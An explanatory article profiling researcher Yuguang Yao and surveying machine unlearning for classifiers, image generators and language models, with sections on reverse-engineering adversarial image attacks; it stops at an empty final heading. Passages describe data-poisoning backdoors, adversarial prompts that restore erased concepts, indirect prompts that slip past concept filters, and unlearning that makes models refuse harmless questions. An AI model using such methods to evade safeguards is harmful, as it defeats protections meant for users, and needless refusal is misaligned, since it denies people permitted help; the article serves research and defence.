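# Yuguang Yao on machine unlearning for large language and diffusion models

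## Who is Yuguang Yao, and what has Yao worked on?

Yuguang Yao is a machine-learning researcher at Intuit, the financial-software company, and has co-authored several papers on machine unlearning. This means changing a trained model so that chosen data, concepts or abilities no longer affect what it does, while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. Yao began publishing on the subject during a doctorate at Michigan State University, and also worked there on adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

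Yao's personal homepage lists a bachelor's degree in automation from Tsinghua University in Beijing (2014 to 2018), then doctoral study split between Tsinghua and Michigan State, and a doctorate at Michigan State under Sijia Liu from January 2021 to May 2025. The earliest entries on *Yuguang Yao*, a page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, concern wireless networks, including a radio system for shared bicycles, but Yao later changed subject. Yao interned at Cisco Research from February 2023 to June 2024, and Yao's *CV* lists an October 2023 talk at Cisco on unlearning and two pending patents on the subject. Yao joined Intuit AI Research in December 2024.

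Unlearning is probably not Yao's main subject today. Yao's homepage and CV don't list it under research focus. Both put language-model agents first, meaning language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The ACL Anthology's author page for *Yuguang Yao* lists two agent papers from 2026. RIMRULE turns an agent's past failures with tools into short rules and adds them to its prompt. ToolPRMBench tests the models that score an agent's work step by step.

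Yao's part in the unlearning papers varies a good deal. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the supervisor. Yao is fourth of eight authors on *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), by Jia, Liu and colleagues, on image classifiers, and fourth of eleven on *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, a test set for image generators. Yuguang Yao is seventh of fourteen on the survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), by Liu, Yao and colleagues, where the second author is a different Yao. Yuguang Yao's largest role is in *Safety Mirage* (2025), by Chen, Yao and colleagues, on language models that also take images as input. Yao is listed second, after Yiwei Chen, with a note that the two contributed equally.

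A fifth paper, on which Yao is sixth of nine authors, addresses relearning, in which supposedly removed knowledge returns after a little further training. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a penalty during unlearning that makes the model less sensitive to later training on an unrelated task. They report that this improved robustness by an average of 23% over an existing method across six such tasks. All of these papers are joint work, and the positions in them belong to their author groups.

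In the unlearning literature, "Yao et al., 2023" refers to Yuanshun Yao, not Yuguang Yao. Yuanshun Yao wrote the cited paper, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), with two colleagues, Xu and Liu, at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Both Yaos worked on the *Rethinking* survey, with Yuanshun as second author. The reference list of *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also includes a 2024 paper by a third Yao, Jin Yao, directly above Yuanshun Yao's. Yuguang Yao has a first-author preprint from 2023, but it is about adversarial attacks.

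### What unlearning means

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 photographs to identify bird species, and a photographer then withdraws permission for 200 of the photographs. Those 200 are the forget set, the examples whose influence the company has to remove. The other 9,800 are the retain set, on which the model should behave as before.

The sure way to remove the 200 photographs' influence is exact unlearning, which means discarding the model and training a new one on only the other 9,800. Nothing of the 200 can remain because the new model was never trained on them. Retraining a large model takes a great deal of computation, so most research goes into approximate unlearning, which updates the existing model with less computation and aims for a result close to retraining.

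One such update simply continues training on the retain set for a while, in the hope that the rest fades. Another is gradient ascent. Ordinary training shifts the model's internal numbers, its weights, in the direction that lowers its error on an example; gradient ascent shifts them the opposite way on the forget set. Pushed far enough, that damages everything else the model can do. Methods for language models therefore usually balance two aims, which Wang and colleagues write as minimising

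$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. The first term is small when the model has forgotten what it should, and the second is small when the model still performs well on the retain set. $\gamma$ sets how much the second term counts.

A model retrained without the photographer's pictures may still name the birds in them correctly, because it has learned the same species from other pictures. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the retrained model as the standard to match. An approximate method that misidentifies the birds in every withdrawn photograph could be further from that standard than one that gets many of them right.

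The photographer wants to remove the influence of particular data. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop explaining how to make a toxin is trying to remove an ability, and hardly cares which pages the model learned it from. Liu and colleagues separate these two aims, while granting that they overlap. They connect removing data influence mainly with intellectual property, and removing abilities with safety. The aim affects how anyone can check the result. The photographs can be listed, so evaluators can compare the model with one retrained without them. Nobody has a full list of the text behind a chatbot's knowledge of toxins, and retraining a large language model is too expensive anyway, so evaluators have to judge the model by its responses.

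### Recovering an attack from the attacked image

Yao started working on adversarial attacks before machine unlearning, then worked on both at the same time. A preprint on attacks and the first version of the sparsity paper came out within about a month of each other in spring 2023.

An adversarial attack adds a very small perturbation $\delta$ to an ordinary image $x$, giving the attacked image $x' = x + \delta$. A common limit is 8/255, meaning that no colour value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A person will normally not notice the difference, but the classifier's answer can change completely. In one example, the true label is "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, and the attacker's chosen label is "shower curtain".

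That example comes from *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), on which Yao is joint first author with Yifan Gong of Northeastern University. The paper's method estimates what an attacker added to an image already known to have been attacked, whereas most earlier work tried to detect attacks or build classifiers that withstand them. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the work through a programme on the reverse engineering of deceptions.

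The tool is a denoiser $D$, a neural network that receives the attacked image and returns an estimate of the clean one. Subtracting gives the estimated perturbation:

$$\hat{\delta} = x' - D(x')$$

$D$ performs badly when it is trained on pairs of attacked and clean images only to minimise the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the clean image. The classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean image in only 42.80% of cases. Because the attack's perturbation is so small, a denoiser can achieve a low pixel error and still leave enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier, or smooth away detail needed for classification.

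Gong and colleagues therefore add the classifier's own predictions to the training loss:

$$|D(x') - x| + \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(D(x')), f(x)) + \mathrm{CE}(f(x + \hat{\delta}), f(x'))\big]$$

The function $f$ is a classifier, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how far apart two of its predictions are. The first CE term is low when the classifier's prediction for the denoised image is close to its prediction for the clean one. The second is low when adding the estimated perturbation to the clean image leads to a prediction close to the one the real attack produced. Without the second term, a denoiser could restore the right label and still estimate the perturbation poorly. Training also uses cropped and spliced versions of the images, except where the cropping or splicing itself would change the classifier's prediction.

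The comparison below includes Denoised Smoothing, an existing method that trains on pixel error and the clean prediction but has no term for the adversarial prediction.

| Method | Pixel error (lower is better) | Agreement with clean prediction | Agreement with adversarial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain denoising | 9.32 | 42.80% | 71.97% |
| Denoised Smoothing | 19.19 | 86.64% | 72.47% |
| Gong and colleagues | 13.04 | 85.71% | 80.43% |

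Plain denoising gives the lowest pixel error but restores the clean label far less often than the other methods, which is good evidence against optimising pixel error alone. Denoised Smoothing restores the clean label slightly more often than the new method, but its estimate of the perturbation, which is what an investigator would want, reproduces the attack hardly better than plain denoising's does.

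The method also works on some attacks it was not trained on. On AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, agreement with the clean prediction was 94.58%, compared with 84.69% under plain denoising. The extra terms helped more on Feature Attack, which others had used to evade detectors. There, agreement with the adversarial prediction rose from 26.97% under plain denoising to 63.48%.

The method does much worse against an attacker who knows the denoiser and can search for a perturbation that still works after denoising. Against such attacks, agreement with the clean prediction was only 36.29%, compared with 33.20% for plain denoising, so most of the method's advantage is gone. It looks useful for examining attacks that weren't designed to get around it, but as a defence against those that were, it would fail on most images.

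### Identifying the model behind an attack

A perturbation may also carry information about the model the attacker used to compute it. In the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. The resulting pattern depends on the classifier's weights. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a second network could infer information about the classifier from this pattern. Yao is one of three joint first authors, and the paper appeared at the WACV computer-vision conference in 2025.

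They trained 135 classifiers to attack, which they call victim models. These covered every combination of five architectures, three kernel sizes (the width of the patch of pixels a layer processes at once), three activation functions (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output) and three levels of weight sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They then used seven types of attack on these models and trained a small network to identify the four traits from the result. The network had no access to the victim model.

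The network's performance depends heavily on its input. It works best with the true perturbation, but an investigator would normally have only the attacked image. So the authors added a denoiser, starting from the one in the 2022 paper, to estimate the perturbation before it reaches the network. The figures here are for PGD, which repeats the gradient step several times, at a strength of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

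| Trait | Guessing at random | From the true perturbation | From the estimated perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 20% | 96.13% | 84.58% |
| Kernel size | 33.3% | 97.55% | 88.18% |
| Activation function | 33.3% | 95.26% | 85.04% |
| Weight sparsity | 33.3% | 79.99% | 63.92% |
| All four correct | 0.7% | 73.11% | 46.05% |

Weight sparsity is the hardest trait to identify, and using the estimated perturbation lowers accuracy in every row. Even so, identifying all four traits correctly nearly half the time, out of 135 possible combinations, is striking given that the image looks normal.

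PGD is a favourable case, however. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for an especially small perturbation, the network gets all four traits right 79.29% of the time from the true perturbation, but only 19.44% from an estimate. Traits are also harder to infer from attacks made without access to the victim model's internals. For Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, average accuracy on the other three traits was about 44% on a single architecture, even from the true perturbation, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

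The network had not seen any of these test images before, but it had trained on the same attack types and victim models. It did worse when conditions differed from training. The more the test attacks differed in strength from the training attacks, the lower its accuracy. A network trained on one type of attack worked fairly well on similar types, such as other attacks that cap the largest change to any pixel, but poorly on the rest. Yao and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when the victim model's architecture was missing from the training data, even if the other traits were unchanged. Training on a mixture of attacks helped with every type except Square Attack, and training on a mixture of architectures also helped. Smaller changes to the attack settings did little harm. Accuracy never fell below 88.95% when the PGD step size differed between training and testing.

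The network can also output only the five architectures on its list, so it would misidentify an attack computed on any other. All five are convolutional networks of modest size, and an investigator could not be sure that a real attacker had used one of them.

The authors suggest a defence against transfer attacks, where someone computes an attack on one model and uses it on another. A defender who can infer the first model's traits can deploy a model that differs in them. In their test, the target model classified none of the attacked images correctly without a defence. Changing only its sparsity raised that to 10.9%, changing only its activation function to 50.1%, and changing all three traits other than architecture to 66.3%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 91%. In the paper's results, however, the attacks that transfer most easily between two models are also the hardest to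 trace to their source, because the two models respond to pixel changes in much the same way.

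## How well does unlearning work on image classifiers and image generators?

In the first unlearning paper Yao co-authored, from 2023, Jia and colleagues found that unlearning methods that need little computation come much closer to retraining when most of a classifier's weights are zero. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on image generators and found a serious weakness in every one. Newer methods score much higher on the same test, although it misses some of the ways they fail.

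### Classifiers

Pruning a network means setting its less important weights to zero. The method that takes the least computation is to pick a target, such as 95% of the weights, and remove those closest to zero all at once. Networks usually have far more weights than they need, so accuracy often falls only slightly. Jia and colleagues proposed to "prune first, then unlearn", which means pruning the trained model and then running an ordinary approximate unlearning method on it.

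The main example was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The task was to make it forget one whole class, such as frogs. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures to be forgotten that the model no longer classifies correctly. Retraining without the class gave 100% but took 43 minutes. Fine-tuning the original model on the other nine classes took 2.5 minutes but reached only 22.53%, so the model still classified more than three-quarters of those pictures correctly. With 95% of the weights pruned, the same fine-tuning reached 73.64%, and accuracy on test images from the other classes stayed at about 94%.

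The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a developer removes a single example by gradient ascent, undoing the steps that the example contributed to training. The result still differs from a model that never saw the example, because each of those steps also affected every later one. The distance between the two models' weights is at most of the order of

$$\eta^2\, t\, \lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\rVert_2\, \sigma(m)$$

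Here $\eta$ is the size of each training step and $t$ is the number of steps. The mask $m$ is 0 for pruned weights and 1 for the rest, so the middle term is the distance the unpruned weights moved in training. The last term, $\sigma(m)$, measures how sharply the training error curves along those weights. Pruning leaves fewer weights to move, which lowers the bound.

The experiments are better evidence than this upper bound, because lowering an upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. The bound also covers only gradient ascent on one example, while the method that gained most from pruning in the experiments was fine-tuning.

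Pruning first requires someone to decide how many weights to remove. A one-step version avoids this by fine-tuning the original model to minimise

$$L(\theta; D_r) + \gamma \lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term is the ordinary training error on the retain set. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by $\gamma$, which sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, while the training error counteracts it only for weights needed to fit the retain set. In the class-forgetting test, this version reached 100% unlearning accuracy in 2.53 minutes, with test accuracy of 93.40%, compared with 94.83% for retraining.

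A score of 100% is the right target only because the forget set is a whole class. When the forget set is a random tenth of the training images, the retrained model scores 5.41%, because it still recognises most of the withdrawn pictures, as the retrained bird model did. A method that got them all wrong might reveal which pictures had been withdrawn. The one-step version came closest to retraining, at 5.35%, when $\gamma$ started high and shrank during fine-tuning. With a constant $\gamma$ it scored 6.60%, which is further from the retrained model's score.

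Accuracy alone can't show whether traces of particular pictures remain, so Jia and colleagues also used membership inference, an attack that uses a model's confidence to predict whether an image was in its training data. The attack labelled 13.12% of the forget set as unseen by the retrained model and 12.71% as unseen by the one-step model. These rates are close, but the attack is a weak detector of leftover traces, because it was wrong about 87% of the forget set for the retrained model, which had never seen any of those images.

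The gaps are larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With random images forgotten, unlearning accuracy was 24.76% for retraining, 20.77% for the one-step version and 0.78% for plain fine-tuning. On membership inference, the one-step version scored 36.80% and retraining 49.80%. The penalty helps a great deal, but the result on this harder dataset still differs clearly from retraining.

The same approach can remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. In the paper's test, the attacker added a small patch to 10% of the images and changed their labels, so that the patch alone made the model give the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoor with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and weakened it more when about 90% of the model's weights were zero.

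One problem with pruning is that the forget set may have influenced which weights survived. Jia and colleagues saw a sign of this when a more elaborate method, which prunes and retrains repeatedly, gave no unlearning benefit. They attributed this to the method's heavy reliance on the training data. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) treats the pattern of pruned weights as something that must also be unlearned. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, instead use the forget set to choose what to prune. They score each group of weights by how much it matters for the forget set relative to the retain set, and groups with higher scores are more likely to be removed. They also note that the 2023 penalty shrinks weights without removing any, so the model gets no smaller.

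Tai and colleagues report results very close to those of a model retrained and then pruned. Their comparison also shows that a dedicated unlearning method may add little to pruning. When a random tenth of CIFAR-10 was to be forgotten, pruning the original model without such a method came within 0.43 percentage points of the retrained and pruned model on average. Running an existing unlearning method after pruning left a gap of 6.70 points.

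### A common test for image generators

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Requests to unlearn normally concern a concept, such as an artist's style, rather than a list of training images. Before 2024, researchers mostly tested their methods on a few concepts they chose themselves. Zhang and colleagues reviewed ten methods and found no numerical test of what else a model lost when it unlearned a style.

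Their benchmark, UnlearnCanvas, starts with 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, including dogs, towers and sandwiches. They used the online photo editor Fotor to redraw each photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 stylised images. The paper's main text mentions "15M" high-resolution images, but according to the appendix, 15 million is roughly the number of pixels in each image. Every image is labelled by style and object, so evaluators can check whether removing a style also damages objects.

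Suppose the request is to forget Van Gogh's style. The test has four phases:

1. Evaluators fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used open model, on the images, and train classifiers to recognise the styles and objects.
2. They apply an unlearning method to the generator.
3. They prompt it for Van Gogh images and for many others.
4. The classifiers label the results.

Unlearning accuracy here is the share of images from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does not label as Van Gogh. In-domain retention is the share of images in other styles, such as Picasso, that still have the right style. Cross-domain retention is the share of images that still show the right object, such as a dog. There is no retrained model to match, so higher is better on all three measures.

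The classifiers are reliable because the styles are artificial. They identified the style of 98.8% of the images that the fine-tuned generator produced before unlearning, compared with 41.2% in a similar test with WikiArt, a collection of real paintings.

The main experiment covered 50 of the styles and all 20 objects. ESD, the most popular of the nine methods, fine-tunes the generator to steer away from the unwanted concept. UCE directly recalculates the weights that link the prompt to the image, so that the concept's name leads to something else. SalUn finds the weights that matter most for the concept and retrains those to produce a different, randomly chosen concept.

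| Request | Score | ESD | UCE | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget a style | Unlearning accuracy | 98.58% | 98.40% | 86.26% |
| | In-domain retention (other styles) | 80.97% | 60.22% | 90.39% |
| | Cross-domain retention (objects) | 93.96% | 47.71% | 95.08% |
| Forget an object | Unlearning accuracy | 92.15% | 94.31% | 86.91% |
| | In-domain retention (other objects) | 55.78% | 39.35% | 96.35% |
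| | Cross-domain retention (styles) | 44.23% | 34.67% | 99.59% |

ESD and UCE forget styles almost equally well, but UCE does far more damage to everything else. ESD also does a lot of damage when the target is an object. SalUn forgets less and has the best overall balance of the nine methods. But UnlearnCanvas shares several authors with SalUn, and it tuned SalUn while running ESD largely with its published settings. This may account for some of SalUn's lead.

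Zhang and colleagues conclude that cross-domain retention is harder than in-domain retention. Their figures support this for eight of the nine methods when the target is an object, but for only six when it is a style. The three exceptions, ESD, SalUn and EDiff, keep objects better than other styles. The pattern looks more like a common side effect of particular methods than a general rule.

Narrower requests are much harder. The team also tried to remove 50 specific pairs, such as dogs in Van Gogh style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other subjects in Van Gogh style. ESD removed 91.42% of the targets but kept only 4.88% of images in the same style and 14.72% of those with the same object. The authors suggest that ESD works from a single prompt and so can't define the unlearning scope, the boundary between what the model should forget and what it should retain.

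The scoring of object-style pairs probably penalises precise methods, which may partly explain SalUn's low score of 42.21%. An image counts as forgotten only if the classifier finds neither the object nor the style. A model that produced a Van Gogh cat when asked for a Van Gogh dog would therefore fail, even though it had avoided the forbidden pair.

When the team removed six styles one after another, UCE's average retention fell from 81.42% after the first request to 29.38% after the second and 11.31% after the last, while SalUn's ended at 60.19%. Some erased styles also came back. ESD's unlearning accuracy on the first style fell from 100% to 75% by the time it had removed all six. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which supposedly erased knowledge stays in the weights and resurfaces after fine-tuning, even on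 unrelated data. Adversarial prompts optimised to recover the erased concept also pushed all nine methods below 60% unlearning accuracy.

### What the scores leave out

The classifier has to give every image some label, so an unrecognisable picture can count as successful forgetting. After ESD removed an object, the model's images often showed only textures resembling waves or foliage, which the classifier mostly labelled "Sea" or "Trees". The benchmark also includes FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a reference set. Lower is better, and UCE's 182.01 is much worse than SalUn's 61.05. But FID describes a whole set of images, so it can't show whether the pictures generated for a particular forgotten object are sensible.

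Retention scores have the same weakness, because a classifier may still recognise a style that has visibly deteriorated. SalUn's average score for keeping styles after forgetting an object is 99.59%, but in the image comparisons in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), it failed to remove jellyfish completely, and styles such as Monet and Pop Art became obviously worse.

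Art styles are also a convenient substitute for harmful content, because each of the 60 has a consistent look and a definite label, while people disagree about where violence or nudity begins. The generator learned these versions of the styles in a short round of fine-tuning, and concepts from its much larger original training could be harder to remove. A high score is therefore good evidence that a method can remove styles and common objects, but weaker evidence that it can remove harmful content.

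### Where the best methods now stand

The highest scores now come from methods that don't change the generator's weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the generator's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. If some features respond mainly to dogs, suppressing them while the generator produces an image should remove the dog. SAeUron, a 2025 method, works this way. But related concepts often share features, so removing cartoon dogs also damages cartoon flowers.

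In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) introduce SAEParate, which trains the autoencoder to produce similar feature patterns for images of the same concept and different patterns for images of different concepts. The first column below averages the six scores for styles and objects, and the other columns cover style–object pairs.

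| Method | Average, styles and objects | Pair forgotten | Same style kept | Same object kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 77.61% | 91.42% | 4.88% | 14.72% |
| SalUn | 92.43% | 42.21% | 62.45% | 70.93% |
| SAeUron | 94.03% | 63.00% | 16.98% | 75.84% |
| SAEParate | 97.09% | 94.11% | 93.49% | 91.66% |

The improvement on pairs is very large and, on this benchmark, nearly solves what was the hardest test of precision in 2024. But SAEParate needs labelled examples to learn which concepts to separate, and the main experiments trained it on the benchmark's own styles and objects, though with different prompts. Kim and colleagues also report better forgetting than SAeUron on styles that the autoencoder had not seen.

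Methods also seem to be getting better at handling repeated removal requests. SAEParate avoided SAeUron's collapse in retention when the team removed five objects in a row. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) reports that another new method removed six domains, one at a time or together, with better forgetting and retention than earlier methods.

Image quality is a bigger concern. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to look for visible faults such as grey blobs. It found them in 57% of SAeUron's images, compared with 2% of the generator's images without unlearning. Suppressing features strongly enough to erase an object pushes the generator's internal activity far outside its normal range. On a sample of images from a related method,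 SAEmnesia, people found faults in 90.7%, while the vision-language model flagged 39.5%.

Their remedy uses the features only to locate the object, then overwrites the object's patches in the internal image with patches from elsewhere in the same picture. This cut SAeUron's fault rate to 16.3%. The best version averaged 95.33% across the three object scores, about level with SAEParate's 95.12%, but still produced faults in 22.5% of images. SAEParate suppresses features much as SAeUron does, so it may well have the same problem, but its main results include no comparable count of faults.

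Such small differences between papers mean little, because the same method can score differently in each. SAeUron's average object score is 82.29% in Cassano and colleagues' paper and 89.96% in Kim and colleagues'.

Some evidence suggests that these methods work on harmful content. Across 4,703 images, an automatic detector found 743 exposed body parts with the unmodified generator, 18 with SAeUron and 21 after adding patch replacement. However, deliberate attacks using optimised prompts lowered unlearning accuracy for objects from 91.10% to 56.20% with patch replacement on SAEmnesia.

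Even an ordinary prompt can get past a filter if it refers to the target indirectly. UnlearnCanvas prompts name the style and object directly, but a model that has unlearned mammals should also not draw a poodle. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, look up relationships like this in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and edit the encoded prompt before the generator uses it. On a separate benchmark, this reduced the score for such evasions from 29.54 to 10.02, while the UnlearnCanvas average improved only slightly.

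Both the autoencoder methods and prompt editing leave the unwanted concept in the generator's weights. Kim and colleagues see an advantage in letting an operator switch the intervention off. That suits a company running the generator on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model could also switch the intervention off.

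## What does it mean to make a language model unlearn something?

The survey *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, which first appeared in February 2024 and later in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tries to define unlearning. Liu and colleagues divide the problem into four parts: the target, the erasure of its influence, effectiveness inside and outside the unlearning scope, and efficiency. They criticize earlier work for often leaving the scope vague, which made it unclear how much a model should have forgotten.

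Suppose a publisher asks a developer to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. The developer has to decide whether the target is the text of the novels or everything the model knows about Harry Potter. Erasing the target's influence is harder than deleting the books from the training data, because the model may have learned the same things from news articles and fan discussions. To be effective, unlearning must still work when someone rephrases a question or asks it in another language, and it must preserve the model's other knowledge. Efficiency includes computing time, memory, and whether a method works for someone who can only send prompts and read replies.

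### Where the forgetting should stop

The difficult cases are close to the boundary between what a model should forget and what it should keep. In one example from the survey, a model should forget economics but keep econometrics, the statistical methods that economists use. A question about estimating how price affects demand belongs to both. A model could lose econometrics and still do well on a broad test of general knowledge, so Liu and colleagues want evaluators to test material closely related to what the model should forget. They admit that it is sometimes unclear what the model should keep.

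Later experiments found damage well outside the scope. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies requests to stop a model from reproducing songs and books word for word. The first problem is finding the text, which can be scattered widely. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training collection, and the places that quote it include a Python file and a food review.

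The team then removed this problem by giving the unlearning method the exact passages they would later test. Each request covered 50 works. Across six models, a standard method called SimNPO cut the number of passages the model could reproduce from those works by 99.4% on average, but it also cut the number from works outside the request by 86.3%. Accuracy on factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep, fell by 6.5 percentage points.

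Another method, UNDIAL, left the average score on six general benchmarks almost unchanged in the three models tested, but it reduced the passages they could reproduce from other works by 84.1%. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have thought the edit was precise. Losing the ability to recite other songs may do no harm, but the change went far beyond the request.

Unlearning can also worsen a model's answers to harmless questions. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), some methods teach a model to treat words from the forget set as triggers, so it answers badly whenever they appear, even in a question about something else.

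### What the model learns to say instead

Liu and colleagues write the usual balance between forgetting and retaining in a form that includes the model's replies:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $\ell(y\mid x;\theta)$ is the model's error when it should answer prompt $x$ with reply $y$. In the first term, $y_f$ is the reply the developer wants after unlearning. The second term is the ordinary training error on the retain set, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\gamma$ earlier.

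If the prompt asks which sport Harry plays, the developer has to choose $y_f$. A refusal such as "I don't know" is clear, but the model may start refusing harmless questions. A substitute answer keeps the reply fluent. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, who tried to remove Harry Potter from a model in 2023, replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball". But a reader can't easily tell such an answer from a hallucination, a false statement that the model makes up.

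The developer can also push the model away from the correct reply without specifying a replacement. In one of the survey's examples, a model treated this way gave a fictitious author's name as "John Smith", followed by a stray fragment of text. Yuan et al. (2025), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that this approach has unpredictable results and may produce hallucinations. They also find that when the developer does specify a replacement, the usual protections for the model's other knowledge are too weak.

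If $\lambda$ is too small, unlearning can also remove knowledge the model should keep. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried gradient ascent with no retain term on a model trained on the Harry Potter novels. The model could no longer reproduce the novels or answer questions about them, but its score on the retain set, made from fan-wiki pages, also fell from 66.9 to 0. Adding ordinary training on the retain set kept that score at 44.2. If $\lambda$ is very large, the retain term dominates and the model stays close to where it started, so it still knows about Quidditch.

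Gradient ascent is especially risky because it has no natural stopping point. The error on a reply is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model stops giving the reply, including weights the model also uses for ordinary English. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a popular alternative, treats the unwanted replies as examples of bad answers and makes smaller changes as they become unlikely.

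### Changing the weights or filtering the prompts

Some methods limit the damage by first finding the layers, weights or neurons that matter most for the target and then changing only those. Liu and colleagues favour this, partly because it needs less computation. They also think researchers have neglected influence functions, which estimate how the weights would have differed if training had left out an example $z$:

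$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the example's error rises fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how the training error curves for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it, which reduces accuracy. The survey suggests doing the calculation only for the weights that matter most for the target.

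Other methods don't change the model's weights. A developer can add instructions to the prompt, or use a second model to catch questions about Harry Potter. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which such guardrails matched fine-tuning on unlearning tests, but they argue that guardrails may not produce genuinely unlearned models. They compare guardrails to certain defences for image classifiers that looked strong until researchers designed better adversarial attacks.

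The guardrail result is probably better evidence about the tests than about the methods. A test that sends questions and scores the answers can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one with a good filter in front of it. A filter does leave the knowledge in place, as the paper argues, but later experiments found that methods that change the weights usually leave much of it there too, which weakens the paper's contrast between the two approaches.

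Unlearning also overlaps with model editing, which replaces one fact with another, such as the name of a new prime minister. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by their goals. Editing aims to give the model a specific new fact, while unlearning doesn't have to supply a replacement. By that standard, the Skyball method is close to editing.

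Training on human preferences, in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer, needs examples of good behaviour, which are expensive to collect. Unlearning can work from bad examples alone, which users and testers already report. In the talk *Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Sijia Liu says that preference training shapes a model's responses, while unlearning should remove what produces them. In practice the difference can be small, because if $y_f$ is a refusal, the first term of the objective is ordinary training to refuse.

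Whether knowledge counts as removed depends on how well the removal withstands attempts to undo it, so Liu and colleagues want adversarial tests. Evaluators would search for prompts that bring the knowledge back and check the model again after further training. Liu and colleagues also suggest building an attacker into the unlearning process, so that each update has to withstand an attempt to recover the knowledge. This takes more computation, though changing only part of the model could reduce it.

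### Copyright and weapons need different evidence

The evidence a developer needs depends on whether the aim is to remove data or an ability. Requests to remove data usually involve copyright or privacy. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models trained on illegally obtained data, as the Federal Trade Commission did in a case over a WW International weight-loss app that used children's health information. Unlearning the data could be a less drastic remedy than destroying the model.

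The standard for unlearning data is still a model retrained without that data. TOFU, a common benchmark, makes this comparison practical by training a model on invented authors in the last stage of training, then having it unlearn some of them. Researchers can retrain without those authors by repeating only that stage. Membership inference is a weak substitute because current versions work poorly on large language models.

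*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* points out that copies of private data may also remain outside the model, in a search index or an agent's saved memory. The system can then retrieve them even after the model has unlearned the data.

A retrained model is a less useful standard for removing weapons knowledge. It could still help with an attack if it had learned the same facts from other data, and matching it would then be a failure. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Besides low accuracy, the developer needs evidence that a determined person can't recover the knowledge.

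In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "machine unlearning" should refer only to the removal of particular data. In one of their examples, a company trains a model on another firm's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics. Refusing to repeat those solutions wouldn't undo the benefit. If a model retrained without them would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model should be worse too.

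They accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if papers state which guarantee they mean. This seems the better solution because the word is already widely used and some requests fit neither group. For example, the publisher of Harry Potter may only want the model to stop reciting the novels. A model retrained without the books might still recite famous passages it learned from quotations elsewhere, so matching that model would not satisfy the publisher.

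### Whether the knowledge is really gone

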